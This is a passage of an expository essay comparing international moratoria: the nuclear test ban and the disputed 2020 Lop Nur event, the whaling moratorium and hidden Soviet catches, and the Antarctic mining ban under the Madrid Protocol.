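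In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about nine times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Verifying a size limit with seismographs requires measuring explosions as well as detecting them, while a complete ban requires only detection. The strength of the signal depends partly on how closely the bomb touches the surrounding rock. The treaty was still stuck in the Senate in the 1980s amid arguments over whether the Soviet Union was cheating, according to a post in *The return of nuclear testing?*, Arms Control Wonk's collection of specialist blog posts. It did not enter into force until 1990.

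The end of the Cold War made a complete ban possible. In 1992 the US Congress temporarily halted American testing. The law allowed 15 more tests, but President Bill Clinton chose not to carry them out. Governments then negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member had to agree, but the talks ended in August 1996 without consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a post by an international movement of doctors against nuclear weapons, recounts. Clinton signed it two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

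The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions and sets no minimum size. The United States takes this to mean zero yield, so any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction is illegal. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told diplomats in October 2026 that the five long-established nuclear powers all share this understanding (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). But the treaty does not contain this definition, and Rodgers and Bermudez point out in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that it is technically difficult to say exactly where a self-sustaining reaction begins.

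Experiments that stay below that line are legal and have become another substitute. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining reaction. SWP counts 34 such American experiments since 1992. The results are used in computer models, along with data from the old explosions, in a programme that costs $10–16 billion a year.

The United States therefore gives up less than its rivals by not testing. Most sources count 45 Chinese tests, and SWP adds that China measured them with poorer instruments. The complete ban protects the American lead, much as Bethe's panel expected the 1958 halt to do, and gives China the strongest reason to cheat.

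### Monitoring without inspections

The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed only three ratifications to enter into force. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty requires all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear capabilities to ratify it, and nine have not done so:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly over doubts about verification in Russia and China.
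- Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

The 1963 treaty's entry rule let it take effect within months but left France and China free to test in the air. The 1996 treaty's rule was meant to bring in every country that mattered, but it lets any one of the 44 states whose ratification is required keep the treaty out of force for everyone. The 1996 treaty had 188 signatures by October 2026. Signatories must not defeat its purpose, and most states observe the ban in practice. India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only countries known to have tested since 1996.

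The CTBTO, the treaty organisation in Vienna, has built most of the monitoring network anyway. Its head, Robert Floyd (2026), reported that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating in February 2026. They use seismographs, underwater microphones, pressure gauges and air samplers, largely the methods that the Geneva experts examined in 1958. The network detected all six North Korean tests and can identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. That is a tenth of the five kilotons that the 170 proposed posts were meant to detect underground.

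In a 2020 paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin estimated that old recordings from known test sites could help the monitoring network detect new explosions there of a few tons or less (cited in Xiaodon Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). These recordings help seismologists notice an event, but they may still be unable to tell what caused it.

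On-site inspections are supposed to settle such cases. The treaty provides for them at short notice, but states can request one only after it enters into force. Until then, no state has to admit inspectors, although the monitoring stations can operate provisionally because their host countries allow it. The United States therefore cannot demand an inspection of a Chinese test site. Both countries are among the nine that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force.

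### The disputed event at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. American reports had expressed concern about Chinese testing since 2019, but this was the first direct accusation that China had violated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and of hiding its explosions by decoupling.

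Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground chamber instead of in close contact with rock. The space around the bomb muffles the shock, so the explosion looks smaller to distant seismographs. To estimate the real yield, analysts multiply the apparent yield by a decoupling factor:

real yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor.

The State Department put the apparent yield at 10 tons. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that says decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, and that the highest factor on record is 70, in a salt dome. With decoupling, the real yield would be 200 to 400 tons in hard rock and up to 700 tons in salt. Experts disagree about the site's geology. Liang reports that China carried out its known tests at Lop Nur in granite and other rock, whereas Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as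 built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling.

Most of the evidence that governments have made public comes from one seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the site, which recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, a report on the website of the American radio station WBHM.

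The treaty organisation was much more cautious. In the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), issued on the day of the accusation, Floyd reported that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. China's ambassador in Vienna soon used this statement to rebut the American charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). On 17 February Floyd added that the network had detected two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, but that they were far below the size it could identify. He concluded that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

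Two days later the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR published its own analysis, which Liang quotes. The signal had strong compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, and weaker shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but earthquakes can also appear to show it, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation and warned that the location was uncertain.

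SWP leans further towards the American view. It places the event beneath the test site and suggests that the second signal came from the chamber collapsing after the explosion. However, Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. Locations based on such weak signals may be far off, so the gap doesn't rule out a collapse, but it means the published data provide little support for one.

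SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear explosion, because chemical blasts in legal weapons experiments are smaller. But that yield estimate depends on decoupling, which the argument is supposed to help establish. Without decoupling, the explosion was equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT, which chemical explosives could produce. American scientists set off 16.3 metric tons of chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel in October 2023, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. SWP accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

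Satellite images are also inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnels without leaving visible traces. The US government may have better evidence that it has not released.

Even small tests can be useful enough for a country to hide. According to the National Academies report, explosions below 100 tons can help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help designers improve more advanced warheads. Rodgers and Bermudez add that a nuclear yield might have been an accident. In 1957, an American safety test unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons. An inspection might therefore confirm that a nuclear explosion took place, but governments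 could still disagree about whether China intended it.

### The threat to resume testing

President Donald Trump had announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42* reported that he also said people in Nevada should have "no worries" about seeing a mushroom cloud in the desert. But DiNanno recalled Trump's announcement in his speech immediately before making the accusation against China, and Kimball still treated the announcement as a threat in October 2026.

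The accusations against China and Russia could matter under American law even if nobody proves them. SWP notes that the US moratorium lets the country resume testing if another state tests, and that the accusations might supply the legal justification. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume testing. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August 2026 that any new test could lead others to follow and set off an arms race.

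Under a Clinton-era directive, the United States could carry out a basic test with few instruments within six to ten months, while a fully instrumented one would take two to three years. SWP, Kimball, and Rodgers and Bermudez all advise against resuming tests. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that rivals have more to learn from new explosions than the United States does. This gives the American government a reason to keep the halt even if it believes that China has broken it. The same reasoning did not stop Kennedy from resuming tests in 1961, but the Soviet tests then were huge and public, unlike anything China may have done in 2020.

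For now the United States is trying to improve its ability to detect small tests. On 30 September 2026 NNSA, the agency that maintains its warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel and recorded the result with seismometers, gas samplers and other sensors to learn how to recognise a decoupled explosion (NNSA 2026). NNSA described the June 2020 event as a decoupled test, as if the question were settled. Better models could make seismologists more confident about the next suspicious tremor, but no one would gain the right to visit the site.

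Governments could arrange visits without the treaty. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four long-established nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the United States and China were discussing reciprocal visits, an idea that China had raised first. The discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, but the report did not mention Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

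## The commercial whaling moratorium

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the 20th century, including nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Its members planned to review the decision by 1990, but the zero limits are still in force.

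Unlike the nuclear testing halt of 1958, the whaling moratorium is legally binding. Even so, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, calculated in *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) that Norway, Iceland and Japan killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024. They killed most of them under exemptions in the whaling rules.

### How the Commission sets catch limits

Fifteen countries signed the whaling convention in Washington in December 1946 to conserve whales so that the industry could keep hunting them. The convention's Commission keeps a Schedule of binding rules on protected species, hunting seasons, minimum sizes and catch limits. A change to the Schedule needs a three-quarters majority and does not bind governments that object in time.

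The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* leaves enforcement to each government, which must prosecute its own whalers and report their offences to the Commission. It also allows any government to issue permits to kill as many whales as it thinks fit for scientific research. Whaling under these permits is exempt from the convention's other rules.

The convention also forbids the Commission from dividing the catch among fleets. The Commission therefore set a single total for all fleets in the Antarctic, and ships raced for the largest share. It counted the total in blue whale units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because these quantities yielded similar amounts of oil. Crews could catch any mix of these species, including the rarest.

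*Too Much Is Never Enough*, a history of Soviet whaling by the biologists Ivashchenko and Clapham, describes how the whaling countries kept the catch limit too high. In 1954 a scientific subcommittee recommended cutting the limit from 15,500 units to 14,500, but the Commission would not cut even 500. When a cut to 14,500 came up again, seven countries lodged objections. By 1965 whales had become so scarce that the Commission reduced the limit to 4,500.

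### The hidden Soviet catch

The Commission was also working with false numbers. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales in all and left about 179,000 of them out of their reports. The cheating began in 1948, two years after the Soviet Union had signed the convention. It was worst in the Antarctic:

| Species, Antarctic, 1946–1986 | Soviet reported catch | Actual catch |
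|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Soviet officials reported more fin whales than their ships had caught. Ivashchenko and Clapham suspect that the officials needed to report enough legal whales to account for the products they had made. In the North Pacific, they also reported female sperm whales as males. This led the Commission to believe that males were under pressure, so it lowered the minimum length to have whalers take more of the smaller females, which were already badly depleted.

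Soviet planners set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and often based each year's target on the previous year's catch. Crews that met their targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salary. In 1966 one North Pacific fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok*, caught 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them against the rules, and still missed its target.

The fleets carried inspectors, but the inspectors worked for the Soviet state. In 1968 inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* threatened captains and harpooners with penalties for taking undersized sperm whales and nursing mothers, and at one point the fleet caught nothing for three days. When the fleet fell behind its target, officials in Moscow told the inspectors to work with the captains to ensure "the unconditional fulfillment of the plan target". The inspectors recorded the violations accurately in secret reports but had no power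 to stop them.

Other governments had reason to suspect illegal Soviet whaling. From 1959 to 1962 the Soviet Union promised to take only a fifth of the Antarctic total, yet it doubled its fleets there from two to four, even though two could easily have caught that share. Foreign delegates may have explained the extra fleets by assuming that Soviet planners did not mind losing money. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the Commission knew about the illegal whaling but probably had no idea of its scale.

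In 1954 Norway proposed that foreign observers sail with the whaling fleets. Soviet delegates, often with Japanese support, delayed this for years. They refused to discuss it while Norway and the Netherlands were temporarily outside the convention, then asked for observers from communist countries only, and later demanded a new division of the catch first. According to a secret Soviet report of 1961, 60 percent of the Soviet fleets' Antarctic kills broke the rules, and honest inspection would remove all of these from the catch. Soviet negotiators also resisted nuclear inspections in these years, but in whaling the resistance did conceal cheating.

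### What observers and DNA tests added

Foreign observers finally joined the fleets in 1972, and the largest illegal catches ended, but smaller ones continued. Soviet crews killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the observer scheme, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. A catcher boat that had killed a protected whale would radio the factory ship, whose crew distracted the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the animal. In *What's the catch?* (2015), Ivashchenko and Clapham add that some observers colluded with the whalers and that a single observer could not stay on deck all day and night.

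Japanese whalers had been falsifying reports too. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) compared the true lengths of sperm whales killed by one Soviet fleet with the lengths Japan reported from the same southern waters. Between 1960 and 1971, only 2.8 percent of the females in the Soviet catch reached the legal minimum of 11.6 metres. Japan reported that 98.1 percent of its females did, and that nearly nine in ten were between 11.6 and 12 metres. No natural population has such a narrow range of sizes. After 1972, Japan's figure for females reaching 11.6 metres fell to 9.1 percent.

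Clapham and Ivashchenko take the fall as further evidence of the earlier fraud, since observers had made cheating much harder. But the Commission also lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres in 1972, so Japanese crews no longer had to add a metre or two to the reported length of a smaller whale. The comparison is strong evidence that the old reports were false, but it can't show how much of the later honesty came from observers and how much from the easier rule.

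The full Soviet story came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Boris Yeltsin, revealed the fraud to 1,500 scientists at a conference on marine mammals. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, the memoir of the Soviet whale biologist Berzin, the editors call Yablokov's speech "a national confession". Other Soviet biologists had kept copies of the secret records, and *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) explains that researchers used them to replace most of the false figures. By 1993 the worst of the cheating had been over for about twenty years, and it was too late for anyone to respond to it.

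Genetic testing later made it possible to check for illegal whaling without access to a ship. In 1993 the biologists Scott Baker and Stephen Palumbi bought whale meat in Japan, copied its DNA in a hotel room and compared the results with samples from known species. They found minke whale, which Japan was hunting for research, but also fin and humpback whale, which it was not hunting. The finding justified an investigation but did not prove illegal hunting, because the meat could have come from old frozen stocks or from whales that drowned in fishing nets. Norway and Japan later set up registers of DNA from the whales they caught, which allow a laboratory to match a piece of meat to a particular legal catch.

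### The 1982 vote

In 1972, a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which then had only 14 members, rejected the idea in favour of separate catch limits for each species and stock. Ten years later, 37 members attended its annual meeting, many of them countries that did not hunt whales, and a proposal to set catch limits at zero won the necessary three-quarters majority.

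The new paragraph in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1986 coastal season and the 1985/86 season on the open sea, "and thereafter". The Commission would keep the provision under review on the best scientific advice, and by 1990 at the latest would assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other limits.

That made the halt sound temporary, but the paragraph had no expiry date. Supporters of whaling would need a three-quarters majority to end the halt, the same majority their opponents had needed to start it. If the limit had lapsed in 1990 unless members renewed it, opponents of whaling would have needed that majority again to keep it.

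A catch limit of zero was also easier to check than the old rules, because any commercial hunt by a country without an exemption was a breach. Observers no longer had to measure whales or count a fleet's catch. But Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected before the deadline, so the moratorium did not bind the countries with the largest hunts. In the 1986/87 Antarctic season, Japanese and Soviet ships killed nearly 5,000 minke whales, a small and still plentiful species.

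### American pressure on Japan

The convention allows governments to object, so it provides no penalty for doing so. The pressure on Japan came from American law. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the president may ban fish imports from a country whose citizens weaken an international conservation programme. The Packwood–Magnuson Amendment of 1979 required the United States to cut a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half if the secretary of commerce certified that the country was undermining the whaling rules.

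This threatened Japan's fishing off Alaska, an industry far larger than whaling. In November 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and that the United States would not certify Japan. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1985) records an early step, Japan's withdrawal of an objection on sperm whales, effective April 1988. Conservation groups sued because they thought the law required an immediate penalty, but the Supreme Court upheld the deal in 1986 by five votes to four.

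Japan kept its promise to stop commercial whaling, but in the 1987/88 season it started hunting in the same Antarctic waters under research permits. The United States certified Japan after all in 1988, and President Ronald Reagan withheld its fishing rights in American waters. The penalty was by then much weaker because American boats were taking nearly all the fish there.

The United States also certified Norway, in 1986, and Norway suspended commercial whaling after the 1987 season even though its objection to the moratorium still stood. When Norway resumed in 1993, President Bill Clinton certified it again but did not ban imports of its fish.

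American pressure therefore worked for a few years, while the United States had something the whaling countries wanted more than whales and could withhold it with little harm to itself. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that a demanding agreement needs a credible punishment, although here the punishment came from one powerful member acting outside the agreement.

### Ways round the zero limit

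Norway has hunted under its objection since 1993. According to the IWC's *Total catches*, a list of reported kills up to 2022, Norway's catch rose from 157 minke whales in 1993 to 736 in 2014 and was 581 in 2022. Norwegian vessels once had to carry an automatic recorder known as a blue box, but EIA reports that the government dropped this requirement in 2023 and that nobody now monitors the hunt.

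Iceland did not object in 1982, so the moratorium bound it. Iceland killed 362 whales under research permits between 1986 and 1989, then left the Commission in 1992. When it rejoined in 2002, it attached a reservation, a statement exempting it from part of the treaty. Leaving and rejoining thus gave Iceland the exemption from the moratorium that it had not claimed in 1982. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006 and killed 148 fin whales in 2022, though in some years it has caught none.

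Japan relied on the convention's article on scientific research. Its Antarctic catch under research permits grew from 273 whales in 1987/88 to 440 in 1995/96 and 866 in 2005/06, and it added a second hunt in the North Pacific in 1994. The convention requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable and lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds, so the meat could legally be sold. Research whaling was therefore a direct substitute for commercial whaling. The hunt was much the same as before, but its legality now depended on the Japanese government's research aims.

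The Japanese research-permit catches on the Commission's list add up to about 17,600 whales between 1987 and 2019. Norway killed about 16,100 under its objection up to 2022, and Iceland about 1,450 under its reservation.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, in 2010. It argued that a hunt on this scale was not research and that Japan was breaking the convention. The court agreed in 2014 and ordered Japan to stop its Antarctic programme. It accepted that research could involve killing whales, but found that the programme's scientific aims did not justify killing so many. The ruling established that a government permit alone does not make a hunt scientific.

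Japan obeyed the judgment and caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It then announced a new research programme with a smaller quota and took about 335 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. That was far below its peak catch but above the average of about 200 in the four seasons before the ruling, when protest ships had disrupted the hunt. The judgment's effect on the catch is therefore less clear than its effect on the quota.

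In December 2018 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Commission, and it left on 30 June 2019 under the convention's withdrawal clause. It resumed open commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped whaling in the Antarctic, where it could no longer claim the research exemption. Its total catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to 307 in 2020, although the hunt later expanded again.

The table also draws on the Commission's list. It leaves out illegal catches and hunting by indigenous communities, and lists each Antarctic season under the year it began.

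| Year | Under an objection or reservation | Under research permits | By Japan outside the Commission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | – | 6,361 |
| 1990 | 0 | 332 | – | 332 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | – | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 | – | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 729 | 0 | 270 | 999 |

Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* counts 1,213 whales killed in 2023, including in indigenous hunts. Countries outside the Commission killed 294 of them.

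### What the whaling countries gave up

The whale catch fell by about nine-tenths between the 1960s and 1986, and most of that decline came before the moratorium took effect. Britain and the Netherlands had stopped hunting in the Antarctic and sold ships to Japan. The Soviet Union scrapped or converted four of its last five fleets between 1975 and 1979. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute the end of Soviet whaling in 1987 partly to the moratorium and partly to the cost of maintaining the one remaining fleet. Cheaper oils had replaced whale oil, and few people in Norway or Iceland still ate much whale meat.

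Norway offers a rough test of whether whaling would have died out without the moratorium. Because it objected, it has been legally free to hunt throughout, yet it has never come close to the 2,000 or so minke whales that EIA says it killed each year before the moratorium. Japan has also been free to set its own limits since it left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, and it caught about a ninth as many whales in 2020 as in 1986. Weak demand at home probably explains much of this. But the comparison is imperfect, because a separate ban on international trade in whale products has closed most export markets. Japan also still can't hunt wherever it likes, because the law of the sea obliges it to cooperate with international bodies on conserving whales.

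The whaling countries did give up catches they valued in the late 1980s. In 1986/87, Japan and the Soviet Union still thought it worth sending fleets to the Antarctic for thousands of minke whales. Four years later, the whole world's catch, apart from indigenous hunting, was 332 whales. Japan evidently wanted to continue, since it had objected to the moratorium and dropped its objection only under threat. The moratorium therefore required a real change in minke whaling, at least for a few years, but much less of a change for the largest species, which whalers had already reduced to remnants.

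Recovering whale populations are weaker evidence that the moratorium worked than they appear. About 50,000 humpbacks now migrate past Australia to feed in the Antarctic, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). Soviet fleets had killed 25,000 humpbacks in Antarctic waters in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, leaving so few that shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close. *IWC70*, a statement by the Swiss conservation group OceanCare, treats such recoveries as proof that the moratorium worked.

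But the Commission had banned the hunting of humpbacks throughout the Southern Hemisphere in 1963, more than twenty years earlier, and the large illegal catches ended in the early 1970s. Those two changes probably helped the humpbacks more than the moratorium did. The moratorium may have helped more later, by keeping whalers away once there were enough humpbacks to hunt profitably again. Other populations have barely recovered. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite an estimate of only about 30 right whales in the eastern North Pacific, where Soviet whalers probably killed most of those that remained.

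### Why nobody has lifted it

To do the work that the 1982 decision called for, the Commission's scientists devised the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for calculating a safe catch from the estimated size of a whale stock and the record of past catches. The Commission endorsed the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial limit.

Members first wanted a system of inspectors and observers. The IWC's 1999 annual report states that the Commission would not consider catch limits above zero until it had completed one. This was reasonable after the Soviet fraud, since false catch records could distort the formula's results as well as hide breaches. Negotiations on the system reached an impasse by 2007. In *Dealing in whales*, the whale scientist Sidney Holt attributed the failure to "essentially political reasons". Many governments now opposed commercial whaling however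 well it was monitored, so they had little reason to agree on the one measure still needed before a new quota.

In 2006, Japan and its allies won a Commission vote, 33 to 32, to adopt a declaration calling the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. A declaration needs only a simple majority, whereas lifting the zero limit would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. A proposed compromise failed in 2010. Japan saw the demand that it end its Antarctic hunt as the main obstacle, though it later gave up that hunt when it left the Commission.

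By 2024 the balance had shifted further towards the opponents of whaling. Members voted 37 to 12 to reaffirm the moratorium, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Norway was the only whaling country to vote against. Iceland abstained, and Japan no longer had a vote.

The Commission met again in Hobart, Tasmania, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, with all 89 member governments present. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Grenada, which had not co-sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on the last day. OceanCare attributes the withdrawal to strong opposition from other members, and adds that Antigua and Barbuda also tried and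 failed to block the Commission's budget.

The exemptions have probably helped the moratorium last. Norway and Iceland can remain members while they hunt, and for three decades research permits gave Japan less reason to leave. The voting rule has also protected the zero limit, but it makes new restrictions harder to pass. Opponents of whaling have tried since the 1990s to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, and in Hobart they again fell short of the required majority, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026).

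## The ban on mining in Antarctica

Nobody has ever run a commercial mine or oil well in Antarctica. The governments that agreed in October 1991 to ban mining there therefore had no existing industry to shut down, unlike the whaling countries a few years earlier. The ban is part of the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement that took effect in January 1998. The protocol does not allow the kind of exemptions that Norway and Iceland used to continue whaling, and no country has left it.

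### Who governs Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of the continent: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap, and most other countries recognise none of the seven. The United States and Russia have made no claim but reserve the right to make one, as Nick Coleman (2024) explained in a report for the information company S&P Global. No country claims the Pacific-facing sector, much of which is called Marie Byrd Land.

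The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set these disputes aside without settling them. While it is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica counts for or against a claim. The treaty's twelve original signatories, and other countries that have since carried out substantial research there, meet every year and make decisions by consensus. They are known as the Consultative Parties.

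Scientists can work in Antarctica without anyone deciding who owns it, but a mining company needs an exclusive right to a deposit before it spends heavily on a mine. Some authority has to grant that right, collect royalties and decide who pays for an oil spill, which is normally the job of a sovereign state. If Australia had licensed a mine in the sector it claims, countries that reject the claim would have rejected the licence too. If a foreign company had started mining there without a licence, Australia would have had to protest or risk weakening its claim. Either dispute could have broken the agreement to leave the claims alone.

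### From voluntary restraint to a mining convention

The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty discussed minerals but thought it premature to include them, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the treaty's handbook. In 1970 survey companies asked whether they could prospect in the surrounding ocean, and the Consultative Parties took up the question. A group of scientists advised them that the risks were great but did not justify ruling out mining from the start.

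In 1977 the Consultative Parties urged their own citizens and other states not to explore for minerals or extract them "while making progress towards the timely adoption of an agreed regime". This was a voluntary moratorium, much like the nuclear testing halt of 1958, and its stated purpose was to give governments time to write rules for mining. Nobody opened a mine in the years that followed, but this is weak evidence of restraint because a mine probably wouldn't have made money.

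Governments needed until 1981 just to agree to negotiate, and the handbook credits the breakthrough to a paragraph on territorial sovereignty. Six years of talks then produced the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), which negotiators adopted in Wellington on 2 June 1988. It divided mining into stages and controlled the later ones more tightly:

- Prospecting meant looking for promising areas with surveys, samples and drill holes up to 25 metres deep. It needed no permit, but the government responsible had to give nine months' notice and assess the effects on the environment.
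- Exploration meant drilling and digging to measure a particular deposit. A new international commission first had to open the area, and a formal objection from any one member would keep it closed.
- Development meant commercial production, for which the operator needed a further permit.

A committee of ten countries would have issued the permits for each area that the commission opened. Four seats were for countries with territorial claims, including any that claimed the area in question, and six were for countries without claims, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Approving the terms for a mine would have required two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. This would have given claimants a large say over mining in their sectors without requiring any other country to accept that they owned the land.

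The convention also made operators liable for environmental damage even if they had not been careless. Companies could not apply to explore until governments had agreed on detailed liability rules, again by consensus. In *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1989), Peter Beck of Kingston Polytechnic called the convention "a major addition to the Antarctic Treaty System".

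### The reversal of 1989

The convention could take effect only if all seven claimants joined it, since the committees could not otherwise be set up for every part of Antarctica. In May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a complete ban on mining. France soon took the same position. Either country alone could have stopped the convention. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, which keeps the official record of the convention, lists nineteen signatures, including those of every claimant except Australia and France, and no ratifications.

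Writers often trace the reversal to the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that hit a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil in cold, remote waters. Two months earlier, an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, had run aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked diesel near an American research station. The accidents made it harder to believe that companies could drill safely in Antarctica, where conditions are much harsher than in Alaska. Environmental groups had campaigned against the convention for years, and in France the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau led a popular petition against it.

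The dates of the signatures suggest that the oil spill alone was not enough to turn governments against the convention. The United States had signed in November 1988 and did not abandon the convention after the spill on its own coast. Britain signed two days before the spill. China, Czechoslovakia and Japan all signed after both the spill and Hawke's announcement. These governments knew about the same accidents as Australia and France but drew a different conclusion.

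Australia had other reasons to change course. Hawke's Labor Party was courting environmentally minded voters, whose second preferences helped it win the election of March 1990. His treasurer, Paul Keating, had objected to the convention on economic grounds. Australia was already a major mineral exporter, and subsidised mines in Antarctica might have competed with its own. Under the convention, Australia would also have had to share control over the 42 percent of the continent it claims. A ban would keep competitors out and leave the claim as it was.

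These motives all favored a ban, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Australia's economic interests meant it had little to lose from a ban, but those interests had existed throughout the negotiations, so public opinion and the accidents better explain the timing. New Zealand and Norway also had claims to protect, and both signed the minerals convention on the first day, so a territorial claim alone did not lead a government to prefer a ban.

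Under the convention, any member of the commission could have kept every area closed to exploration, so the ban gave the convention's opponents less additional legal protection than the word "ban" suggests. But the convention would have made prospecting legal and given companies a recognised route to a permit. A permit would have given a company exclusive rights that the committee could cancel only on limited grounds, such as unacceptable damage or a breach of the rules. *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, a retrospective by Phil Tracey from the Australian Antarctic Division, describes the move from regulated mining to a ban as a rapid change in thinking. The two agreements were adopted little more than three years apart.

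### What the ban covers and how it can change

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) consists of one sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The words "relating to" extend the ban beyond digging and drilling to the search for deposits. The Protocol does not define scientific research or distinguish it from prospecting.

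The ban could take effect only after all 26 countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991 had ratified the Protocol. They all did so within about six years, whereas a similar rule has kept the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty out of force for thirty. Newcomers also have a reason to accept the ban, since they must ratify the Protocol before they can become Consultative Parties and take part in decisions.

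Many people believe that the ban expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* states plainly that it has no time limit. The confusion comes from Article 25, which changes the rules for amending the Protocol fifty years after it took effect:

- Paragraph 1 allows governments to amend the Protocol at any time if all the Consultative Parties agree. Until January 2048 this is the only way to change the ban.
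- Paragraph 2 allows any Consultative Party to call a review conference after that date. If none asks for one, nothing happens.
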